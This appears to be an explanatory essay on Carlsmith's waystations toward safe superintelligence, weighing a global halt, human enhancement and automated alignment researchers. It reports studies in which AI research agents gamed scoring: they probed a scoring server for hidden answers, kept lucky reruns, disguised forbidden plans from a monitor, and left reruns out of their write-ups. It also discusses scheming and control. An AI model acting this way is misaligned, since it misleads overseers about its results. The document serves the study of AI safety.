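# Which milestones to aim for before superintelligence: Joe Carlsmith's waystations and rival proposals

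## What Carlsmith means by a waystation

In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's writing on AI safety, a waystation is an intermediate milestone that, once reached, makes the rest of the path to the final goal much easier. The final goal is safe superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, without humanity losing control of it. Possible waystations include a worldwide halt to AI development and an AI that people can trust to do safety research. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) introduces the term and sets out the candidates, along with a way of thinking about the purpose of each.

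The essay appeared in March 2025 as the third in the series "How do we solve the alignment problem?" The alignment problem is roughly how to get the benefits of superintelligent AI without losing control of it. Carlsmith was then at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization since renamed Coefficient Giving. He had joined full-time in 2019 and led a team that examined the beliefs about AI behind the organization's priorities. He also wrote long reports on power-seeking AI and on scheming, in which an AI deliberately deceives its developers in pursuit of power. Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith* also lists a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford.

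In early November 2025, Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he would join Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in the middle of that month. His job is to help design Claude's character and its constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave. He writes the series in a personal capacity, but Anthropic has a stake in whether AI development stops, so readers may want to know which essays came before the move. The waystations essay did, and it already shows his special interest in AI alignment researchers. The longest treatment of slowing down, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, came afterward, in March 2026. In it, he supports serious work on restraint but disagrees with people who would make it the AI safety community's only focus.

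### Two acceptable endings

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the first essay in the series, Carlsmith sets out two end goals. The first is to avoid loss of control, in which AI systems pursuing their own aims permanently take power from humanity. This could happen through a coup by a single AI, or many AIs with different aims could slip out of human control separately and together end up with all the power, while still competing and trading with one another. The second goal is to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, meaning whatever good such systems could do if they tried and if people let them.

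Carlsmith calls it "victory" when humanity avoids loss of control and gets the main benefits of superintelligence. If humanity avoids loss of control but gives up some of those benefits, he calls that "costly non-failure", and he would accept it if necessary.

Victory in this sense requires only that people be in a position to use superintelligent help. A world that could use it to cure cancer but doesn't would still count, as would one where a totalitarian regime puts it to bad use. People also don't have to build superintelligent agents if narrower AI or enhanced humans can deliver roughly the same benefits. If they do build such agents, a minimal superintelligence is enough, because Carlsmith thinks safe help from one would be the best available tool for the next decisions, including whether to build anything stronger. In a footnote to the waystations essay, he concedes that this makes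 his own destination a waystation of sorts.

### How hard the problem is, and how well people cope

The chance of reaching either ending depends on what Carlsmith calls the problem profile and the competence profile. The problem profile is the set of technical facts that make alignment easy or hard, such as which kinds of training lead to scheming by default, how much competitiveness AI agents lose if their reasoning has to stay readable to humans, and which errors in a training signal produce which kinds of misalignment. People can't choose these facts and don't yet know most of them. The competence profile is the range of problem profiles on which civilization would avoid failure, which people can widen.

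Carlsmith gives the combination in words. Take each possible problem profile, multiply the probability of facing it by the probability of avoiding failure if it is the one we face, and add up the results:

$$P(\text{no failure}) = \sum_i P(\text{profile}_i) \times P(\text{no failure} \mid \text{profile}_i)$$

He attaches no numbers to this, so the ones below are invented, purely to show how the sum behaves.

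| Problem profile | Chance of facing it | Chance of coping with it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 95% | 28.5 points |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 25 points |
| Hard | 20% | 5% | 1 point |

The total is 54.5%. If a project raises the chance of coping with the medium profile from 50% to 70%, the total rises by 10 points, to 64.5%. The same 20-point gain on the hard profile raises the total by only 4 points, to 58.5%, because the hard profile is less likely to be the real one.

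The ranking flips for a pessimist. Someone who puts the easy, medium and hard profiles at 10%, 20% and 70%, with the same chances of coping, starts from 23%. For that person a 20-point gain on the medium profile is worth 4 points and a 20-point gain on the hard one is worth 14. Two people can therefore agree completely about what a milestone would accomplish and still disagree about whether to aim for it, and a good part of the argument between rival strategies seems to have this form. (The other part concerns how much a given effort buys. Twenty points may be much cheaper on one profile than on another.)

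Carlsmith advises raising competence wherever the expected gain is highest, rather than trying to guarantee safety on every profile. He worries that people who insist on provably safe AI will neglect duller methods that would have helped. He also imagines a world where an algorithmic breakthrough lets anyone turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence that can easily take over. Plans built for that world tend toward coercive, centralized global government, which brings other dangers. But he finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and he complains that many approaches seem to amount to "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die."

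### Keeping the frontier inside the safety range

Carlsmith explains competence with a deliberately crude model. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it can build or deploy safely. The job is to keep the frontier inside the range until the range includes superintelligence. He compares this to advising someone climbing Everest to keep going up and not fall.

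Three "security factors" decide how well this goes:

- Safety progress extends the safety range and makes it cheaper to stay inside. It includes work on what AIs are motivated to do, but also limits on what a badly motivated AI could get away with, such as hardening the wider world against attack.
- Risk evaluation keeps track of where the frontier and the edge of the range are, and forecasts where the next step will put them. Tests for dangerous capabilities belong here, as do safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.
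- Capability restraint means steering, slowing or stopping AI development when safety requires it. A cautious company can exercise it alone; governments can impose it through law or limits on computing power.

Carlsmith's analogy is an expedition into a dark cave where some surfaces are coated in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. An explorer with an excellent lamp but no flashlight still steps in the slime, so strength in one factor doesn't make up for weakness in the others.

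The problem is harder when there are several developers. One careful developer offers little protection if a competitor is reckless, and the fear of falling behind gives each a reason to take more risk. But published safety research, common tests, laws and norms help several developers at once. Carlsmith also includes a catch-all he calls "backdrop capacity", the general health of a society's institutions, economy and public reasoning, because all three factors depend on it.

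Carlsmith acknowledges that the model leaves things out. Capability has many dimensions, and safety is a matter of probability, with no sharp cutoff. A developer that *could* build a system safely may also choose an unsafe method, so a wide safety range is not enough to keep anyone safe.

Carlsmith sorts the kinds of labor that could strengthen these factors by when they will be available. Ordinary humans and present-day AI systems are available now. More advanced AI may come later, as may enhanced human labor, which is work by people whose abilities have been raised well above today's levels. The most potent form of enhanced human labor is whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a human brain faithful enough to keep the person's abilities and motives. Both emulations and biologically enhanced people would start out with human motives, but only emulations could run fast and in many copies,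 as AI can.

### The waystations on the list

Most of the milestones in the essay are either a strengthened security factor or a new source of labor. Three get most of the attention, both in the essay and in the wider debate. The first is a global pause on frontier AI development, an extreme form of capability restraint. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about alignment, advocates such a pause. The second is enhanced human labor, which MIRI's leaders see as the step after a pause. The third is safe access to AI short of superintelligence, above all to automated alignment researchers, which OpenAI's former "superalignment" team set out to build.

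AI labor could also serve the other milestones. A narrow "scientist AI" might speed up brain emulation research, or AI systems might help governments negotiate, monitor and enforce a pause. Carlsmith is lukewarm about using AI to help with a pause, because governments could in principle pause now. If the obstacle is political will, it isn't clear how much AI labor would add, though a better understanding of the risks and better enforcement tools might help somewhat.

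Six further waystations get a line or so each in the essay, with the credits in its footnotes. Three of them are mainly technical.

*Formal verification* would let developers prove mathematically that an AI system has certain safety properties, which is the aim of the "Guaranteed safe AI" research agenda. Carlsmith has since cautioned against requiring such proof before moving forward. In the 2026 essay, he argues that very high absolute standards can mislead, because every year of delay exposes the world to other dangers such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. He is more hopeful about a narrower use of formal methods, and in the introduction to the series he names them, along with experiment, as ways to check alignment research that AIs produce.

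*An interpretability breakthrough* would let researchers see inside AI systems far better than they can now, perhaps because someone finds a more transparent way of building them. Carlsmith traces the idea to a 2017 fundraising post by MIRI and to Anthropic's "Interpretability dreams", though Anthropic did not present it as an overall strategy. He also uses relying heavily on interpretability as an example of a plan that might work on one problem profile and fail on another, a difference that a single scale from easy to hard would hide.

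*Much better risk forecasting* could come from improved tests, frightening demonstrations, or AI that helps people reason. Lukas Finnveden, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, has written about the last of these under the name "AI for epistemics". Better forecasting looks more important in light of what Carlsmith wrote in 2026, when he put particular weight on "building the brakes", that is, securing the option to restrain AI development in case stronger evidence shows the need. That option is of little use if people can't tell when they need it.

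The other three are political, and he has been more critical of them.

*A safety-minded coalition* of countries could gather enough power to set the terms for everyone else. The model is the "entente" that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described in 2024: democracies would secure the chip supply chain, scale up quickly and keep key hardware from their adversaries, then use military superiority as a stick and a share of AI's benefits as a carrot. *The Hopium Wars*, a critique of the idea, calls this a suicide race, arguing that China would almost certainly respond in kind and both sides would cut corners on safety. Carlsmith grants that such a coalition could enforce safety rules, but one of his main concerns about restraint in general is that military dominance concentrates power dangerously, even in democratic hands. Amodei's emphasis has since changed. In September 2026, *We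 Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower capability gains, with outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, common standards among companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.

*Deterrence by mutual sabotage* needs no agreement. Each country holds back because it expects its rivals to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead, an arrangement proponents call "mutually assured AI malfunction". Carlsmith first listed this without comment. A year later, discussing the version by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, he thought it "dangerously unstable" because it stops working once a country learns to defend its projects. He adds that it has the advantage of growing out of existing rivalries.

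*A ban on autonomous general agents only* would still allow most other AI. Anthony Aguirre's "Keep the Future Human" proposes not building systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and building "tool AI" instead. Carlsmith agrees that less agentic systems might provide many of the same benefits, but he guesses that the trade-offs will be worse than Aguirre hopes.

### What makes a waystation a good one

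Carlsmith's standard for choosing from this long list is that a good waystation makes it clear why the path becomes much easier from there. People who achieve a pause, or build a trustworthy AI researcher or a working brain emulation, still have to plan the rest of the route.

A bare pause does rather badly by this standard because it provides time without settling what the time is for. Carlsmith makes this point in a 2026 footnote, where he treats both a global pause and tool AI as milestones that need a next step. Permanent restraint would require permanent, intrusive enforcement, and losing the main benefits of superintelligence forever could itself be a catastrophe. So safety work has to continue during the restraint, whether it is done by ordinary researchers, enhanced humans, or humans working with AI that isn't yet superintelligent.

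Chris Leong, in a comment under the original essay, suggested separating waystations from "endgames". An endgame is a situation where AI poses almost no existential risk, either permanently or for as long as people need to work out carefully what should come next. Only some waystations qualify, and one strategy may treat as an endgame what another treats as a stop along the way, such as a permanent tool-AI regime. Carlsmith's own destination, safe access to superintelligence, is not automatically an endgame. By his definitions, one developer could solve the alignment problem while a more reckless one is about to cause a loss of control that it is too late to stop. A strategy that ends with safe access may therefore need another stage.

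Some people have looked for a shortcut in the form of a "pivotal act", a single action that someone takes with the help of a powerful AI and that drastically improves the world's safety. MIRI described a strategy of this kind in 2017. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky once wrote that he would accept an AI able to perform such an act if the chance of its killing more than a billion people were below fifty percent. Carlsmith has two main objections. The idea tends to assume that the world is doomed by default, which he doesn't take for granted. More importantly, he thinks the security factors can get stronger through a very large number of actions by a very large number of people, without any one action being decisive. He credits this point to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argued in 2022 that the search for single pivotal acts produces unrealistic ideas of what AI companies should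 do.

The strength of this objection depends on the problem profile. If each improvement in testing, security or regulation lowers the risk a little, the small gains add up and no single decisive action is needed. The objection is weaker if any one reckless developer could cause an existential catastrophe, since restraining nine developers out of ten might then do little good. Even then, inspectors, chip makers, legislators and others could restrain the tenth through their combined efforts. Carlsmith therefore recommends working toward several waystations at once.

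## Building trustworthy AI alignment researchers first

The best-known candidate for a first waystation is an AI that people can trust to do alignment research. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed it in a 2022 essay as a "minimal viable product" for alignment, meaning an AI just capable and safe enough to help with the rest of the problem. OpenAI adopted a version of the idea in July 2023. Its new Superalignment team, led by Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it on a very large scale. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to that point. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike publicly complained that the company had put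 products ahead of safety and that the team had struggled to get computing power.

OpenAI still wants to build automated researchers. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it reported that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says such a system could also work on alignment. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, although more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI now makes no promise to solve safety by a certain date. It says it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself, and can't assume alignment will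 keep pace. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

### Carlsmith's argument for the detour

In an April 2025 essay, Carlsmith took up Leike's idea of an alignment MVP, which he defines as AI that safely does alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He argues first that once AI can do much of the work of improving AI, capabilities could climb very fast, because each generation helps build the next. If safety work still depends on slow, scarce humans at that point, they probably won't have enough time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR give this worry some current support, and they report that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

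Carlsmith then compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence, one on which humans do all the alignment research and one that goes through an alignment MVP:

1. An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research safely, so it would itself count as an alignment MVP. Weaker systems plausibly would too. Building an alignment MVP is therefore no harder than building an aligned superintelligence.
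2. If humans could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could build an alignment MVP.
3. They could then finish the job with its help, because it does the same research at least as well as they do, and faster.
4. The reverse may not hold. Humans may be able to build an alignment MVP and still be unable to align a superintelligence without one.

The logic is hard to fault, but the conclusion is weaker than it seems. "No harder" could mean "just as hard", in which case building an alignment MVP first gains nothing. The definition of an alignment MVP also includes the word "safely", so the third step doesn't apply to an AI whose research quietly misleads people, and that AI's developers may be unable to tell that they have built the wrong thing.

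The usual objection challenges the first of these gaps, on the grounds that any AI able to do the hard parts of alignment research may already be too dangerous to trust with them. In one version, serious science at the level of top humans requires an agent that plans, understands its own situation and pursues long-term goals, and such agents scheme by default. In another, an AI at that level starts to reflect on what it "really wants" and finds that this differs from what people want. Compared with most sciences, alignment research also requires more thought about human psychology, computer security and other topics that would be useful in a takeover.

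Carlsmith replies that a field can have a long-term goal without every contributor having one, since individual AIs might do limited tasks with short-term targets. He also expects superintelligence to bring difficulties that a top-human-level researcher doesn't pose, so he doubts that the first step is nearly all of the problem. Frontier models' training data already covers the dangerous topics. He adds that the objection implies strong predictions about which kinds of science non-scheming AIs will be able to do, so people can test it.

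If AIs do only limited tasks, though, humans must still do the rest of a top expert's job, which includes deciding which problems matter and whether the results add up to a workable plan. Humans were supposed to be the bottleneck, so the reply leaves part of the bottleneck in place. OpenAI's figures suggest that the work is still divided this way, since high-level planning accounts for a minimal share of what its research agents write. The progress of 2026 therefore weakens the objection for bounded research tasks but is little evidence about the parts of research that the objectors had most in mind.

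If the objection is right, or if even an alignment MVP wouldn't be enough to make superintelligence safe, Carlsmith thinks the remaining options are to never build it or to turn to enhanced human labor.

A developer could have an alignment MVP long before what Carlsmith calls "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that AI-run alignment research is safe and sound. Until then, part of the MVP's safety could still come from human supervision, and in principle this could remain true even of AI researchers well above human level. Supervision need not slow all the research to human speed, because people could review the work as it comes out and step in only when they find a problem, though this depends on how well they can find problems.

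### Which research people can check

Checking AIs' work matters because developers train AIs on judgments of that work and use the same judgments to decide whether to trust it. If the judgments are poor, an AI may cheat in a way that earns a good score, which researchers call reward hacking, or flatter its graders' views. The graders may also be unable to evaluate the output at all.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. In "number-go-up" work, they judge results by a clear metric, such as how well a model predicts text or how often it agrees with a user's mistaken belief. In what he calls normal science, which includes much alignment research, people ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well run, what the result means and what to try next. They still have a good record of answering these questions, because experiments can show them when they are wrong and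 because they can check mathematics.

Conceptual research has neither of these supports. People think about it, argue, and come to a view, but they never get a result that shows whether they were right. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy and futurism. In alignment, the category covers threat models, overall strategies, and proposals that nobody can test yet, which was once true of the first schemes for having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. He classifies work by how it can be checked, regardless of how deep the thinking is. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but he counts it as checkable because it made predictions.

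His plan is to automate the checkable research first and do a huge amount of it, including research on how to check AI work. Automated researchers could run many experiments on "scalable oversight", which means using AI to help people judge work they would struggle to judge alone, for example by breaking a question into smaller ones. They could also study the AI that produced the work, by looking at its internals or testing whether good behavior on easy-to-grade tasks carries over to hard-to-grade ones. With better tools for judging both the work and the AI, people could begin to trust AI with conceptual research.

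Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that building an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He admits that the case for trusting one is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into a single judgment of risk. He is somewhat reassured that companies need to solve much the same checking problems to use AI for biology or product design. But the solutions could come too late if AI automates its own development well before it automates the other sciences.

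Scheming makes all of this harder, because a scheming AI would try to get bad work past the checks or hold back good work. Carlsmith thinks the first capable AI researchers may well not be schemers, particularly if they arrive soon and resemble current models. If they are schemers, developers would have to either detect and prevent the scheming, or use AIs they don't trust, and only for work they can check very thoroughly. He calls the second option frightening and would want it to be temporary.

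### What automated researchers have done so far

Anthropic published two studies in 2026 that test the first stage of such a plan. Both deal with problems that have a score.

The spring study, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, has Leike, by now at Anthropic, among its authors. It concerns a small-scale model of humans supervising something smarter than themselves. A weak AI labels training examples, with mistakes, and a stronger AI learns from those labels. The aim is to get the strong model to perform as well as it would have with correct labels. The measure is the "performance gap recovered":

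$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained strong model} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

For example, if the teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23 on a test of predicting which of two chat answers people prefer. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, each in its own sandbox, sharing code and findings through a forum. They reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. People gave each copy a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the copies settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

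The methods transferred unevenly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human result on coding. The second-best method worked on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

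The agents also gamed the scoring in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could ignore the teacher. On coding, they ran the programs to see which worked. They retrained with many random seeds and kept the run that happened to score best. They also extracted hidden answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, but some of the shortcuts also passed the tests on unfamiliar data that should have exposed them. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten over hundreds of hours. Unlimited submissions also let the agents keep adjusting their methods to the test, which is a reason to discount the 0.97 somewhat.

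*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the August study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, set stricter rules and covered ten known failures, including deception, flattery, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small open model. Each attempt could use one chip for about 30 minutes. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate monitor had to approve their code before each run. The score was the geometric mean of the improvement across several benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero.

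For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about. Anthropic says these methods closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap, depending on the failure. The gains also held when the researchers applied the selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. But scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check meant to reject damaged models was too coarse to catch drops of that size reliably.

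Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans worked on. The comparison favors the AI, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans never saw how their ideas performed, while the AI figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. A fairer test of human guidance compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 that didn't, and the two groups did about equally well.

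The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, or 2.4%. Most of these involved rerunning the same model in the hope of a lucky score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer, and none of those ranked near the top.

The most relevant result for Carlsmith's plan comes from a smaller experiment in the same study, in which a model helped to align a slightly more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated behavioral audit, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the audit, which had been an independent test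 in the main experiments, and nobody checked whether the gains would survive heavy further training on other tasks.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got a much weaker result in October. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Sol seems to have copied older techniques. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

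Both models reran nearly identical training and reported the lucky results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns at all. Two newer models, which had probably seen the human paper during training, did better but still fell short of it.

This was a capabilities task with a clear metric, so it should have been on the easy side of Carlsmith's division, but a clear metric was evidently not enough. The difference from Anthropic's results may lie partly in the comparison. Anthropic's agents competed with a week of tuning by two people, and later with untested ideas, while Epoch's had to match an invention already good enough to publish. One human paper is a small sample, and Owen and Bye stress that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. For now, AI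 seems able to search quickly through variations on known methods when each attempt takes few resources. There is only weak evidence that it can find a substantially new method in this field, and in all three studies people had to check how the reported scores were obtained.

### Confident and wrong without any scheming

Cherry-picked reruns are fairly easy to catch, because someone can repeat the experiment. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute worry about errors that nobody can catch this way. They assume that the AIs doing the research aren't scheming, and that each generation works with humans to study whether the next is safe. This work produces an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next generation isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the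 developer deploys the new generation, which then helps to assess its successor.

Such an assessment depends on tasks that have no clear criteria and that people judge badly in systematic ways. One is deciding what a test result means. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to do great harm and see what happens, so researchers use substitutes such as honesty tests and have to judge how much these reveal. Even in the August study, where researchers can use a benchmark to check whether a score rose, somebody still has to decide whether the score measures the right thing.

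Another is adding up evidence that shares a weakness. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all point to safety and all rest on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the AI is not scheming. Treated as independent, ten such papers cut the chance of scheming to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers reveal nothing and the chance goes back to 50%:

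$$P(\text{scheming}) \approx 0.9 \times \frac{1}{59{,}000} + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 5\%$$

The true risk is about 3,000 times the naive estimate, even though every paper is correct within its limited scope. A hundred more papers wouldn't bring the risk below 5% unless some of them tested the theory.

Human researchers make both kinds of mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make them harder to spot. Training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the rest. AI errors may also be unfamiliar. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. Copies of one model share blind spots, and they can produce more work than anyone has time to read carefully. The August study already used Claude models to propose the methods, review the code, run the behavioral audits and grade them. That doesn't make its results wrong,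 but agreement among those steps is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated judges.

Ordinary science survives bad judgment because later work corrects it. Physicists believed for decades in an aether that carried light, and eventually gave it up because of experiments. In alignment, researchers may discover an error by deploying a misaligned AI. This is the paper's strongest point against Carlsmith's plan, which relies on the good human record in normal science, because that record owes a lot to the freedom to be wrong for a while. He would answer that researchers can make most of their mistakes on weaker systems, where they can recover from them. But people also find it hard to check whether lessons from those systems hold for stronger ones.

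The paper's remedies are close to Carlsmith's, but Bowkis and colleagues are less confident in them. One is to train AIs on similar tasks that people can grade, such as predicting the results of alignment experiments, and rely on the skill carrying over to the hard task. To know whether it has, developers need either a much better theory of how AIs generalize or some way to grade the hard task. The other is to use scalable oversight to split a hard question into smaller ones. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help if the smaller questions are easier to judge, but existing methods have no good way to recombine answers whose errors are linked.

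They propose several experiments that could start now. Researchers could give AIs the working notes of finished projects that are too recent for the models to know about, and see whether they reach the right conclusions. They could test oversight methods on people who lack expertise in a subject, with experts supplying the correct answers. Agents could also condense a large body of research into a few new results that humans have time to check. Finally, one team could have an AI plant errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tried to find them. The first team would know how many errors it had planted, so the exercise would show how many were missed, unlike a count of detected cheats such as the 39 in August.

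## Halting AI development first and improving human researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, think the world should stop AI development, use the time to raise human intelligence, and leave alignment to the enhanced researchers. Until then, they think people should not try to align superintelligence, with or without AI assistants. They argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They believe alignment can be solved in principle, but only by researchers who are far more capable than today's geniuses and who, in a line Carlsmith quotes, "never optimistically believe some plan will work when it won't."

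In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team argue for halting AI development. Developers build an AI with an automated process that adjusts up to trillions of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the AI's goals are or set the numbers to give it a chosen goal. Developers can't yet reliably stop current models from gaming tests or from giving harmful answers to people who trick them. Both problems should be much easier than controlling a superintelligence, and developers might not survive their first serious mistake with one.

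Scher and colleagues also reject building an alignment MVP first. They share the worry that an AI able to solve the hard problems would be too dangerous to build, and they doubt that developers could align earlier AIs or control them tightly enough to get useful work. They concede that the plan might work if companies were much more careful than they are now. But their argument doesn't depend on extinction being certain. Even a 10% chance, they say, is far more than people tolerate from nuclear power, where regulators guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

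### What the draft treaty would ban

The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. The main limits apply to training compute, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

- Above $10^{24}$ FLOP, training would be illegal. DeepSeek used about three times that much for its V3 model, so the limit is below what some companies had already done by 2025.
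- Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run on site, after checking that it used only techniques from an approved list.
- Below $10^{22}$ FLOP, anyone could train a model without permission.

People could keep running existing models, but they couldn't spend more than $10^{23}$ FLOP on training one further.

Countries would have 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to see whether the results matched. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory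 onward, which is practical because one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors.

The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, spreads training across scattered sites, or improves AI chips. Medical AI and other narrow applications would stay legal. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. As a last resort, a country could sabotage or bomb a data center that violated the treaty, and the other members would agree not to retaliate.

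The treaty's provision for inspecting suspected secret sites looks weak. An inspection would need the consensus of the executive council, whose first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other could still use satellites, spies and informants, but it already has those without the treaty.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development in the United States. The bill had not become law as of November, according to *Reason* magazine. A national halt would gain little time by itself. Scher and colleagues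 guess that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States stopped.

### How long the halt would need to last

MIRI's team expects that a halt may have to last decades. They would consider lifting it once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and broadly agreed on which methods work, among other conditions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares strategies and lists "not a complete strategy" as one of the halt's drawbacks. Human enhancement is meant to complete the strategy, but it is slow.

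Carlsmith expects any method of enhancing biological brains to take more than a decade. Scientists must first find a method, then produce the enhanced people, who must then do the alignment research. AI could speed up the search for a method, but the alignment research would still go only as fast as a few human brains can work.

A decade may be optimistic. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario for delaying superintelligence until 2040, and readers asked why human enhancement played such a small part in it. One commenter, known for proposing to edit the genes of adult brains, now called that proposal far too optimistic and said it would need big breakthroughs. The commenter thought engineering embryos was quite likely to work within the next couple of decades. But the embryos would have to grow up, so even if the technique were ready today, the first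 enhanced researchers would start work in the late 2040s. If it takes 20 years to develop, they would start in the late 2060s.

Whole brain emulation doesn't require waiting for children to grow up, and emulations could make up for a late start because they could be copied and run faster than a human brain. As a hypothetical example, a hundred copies running at ten times human speed would do a thousand years of one researcher's work every year. But Carlsmith doubts that the technology is near. Some studies suggest that a map of a brain's connections may be enough to recover some of its behavior, but a working copy that people could trust as they trust the original person is still a long way off. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so a large increase in effort could help a great deal.

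Advanced AI could also help with emulation, but the halt would have to allow its use. Even with that help, Carlsmith expects emulation to take longer than building capable automated alignment researchers, because emulation depends on slow laboratory work with real brains. This is one of his main reasons for preferring automated researchers.

### How long a halt could hold

A determined coalition could track most chips because they are large, expensive physical objects. Algorithmic progress is harder to stop, and it steadily reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A secret project with few chips can therefore eventually match a leader who has paused.

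Carlsmith works this out from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute required halves about every 8 months. If a secret project has a fraction $f$ of the leader's compute, it catches up after

$$t = 8 \text{ months} \times \log_2 \frac{1}{f}$$

With 10% of the compute, it needs 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months. With 1%, it needs 6.6 halvings, or about 53 months.

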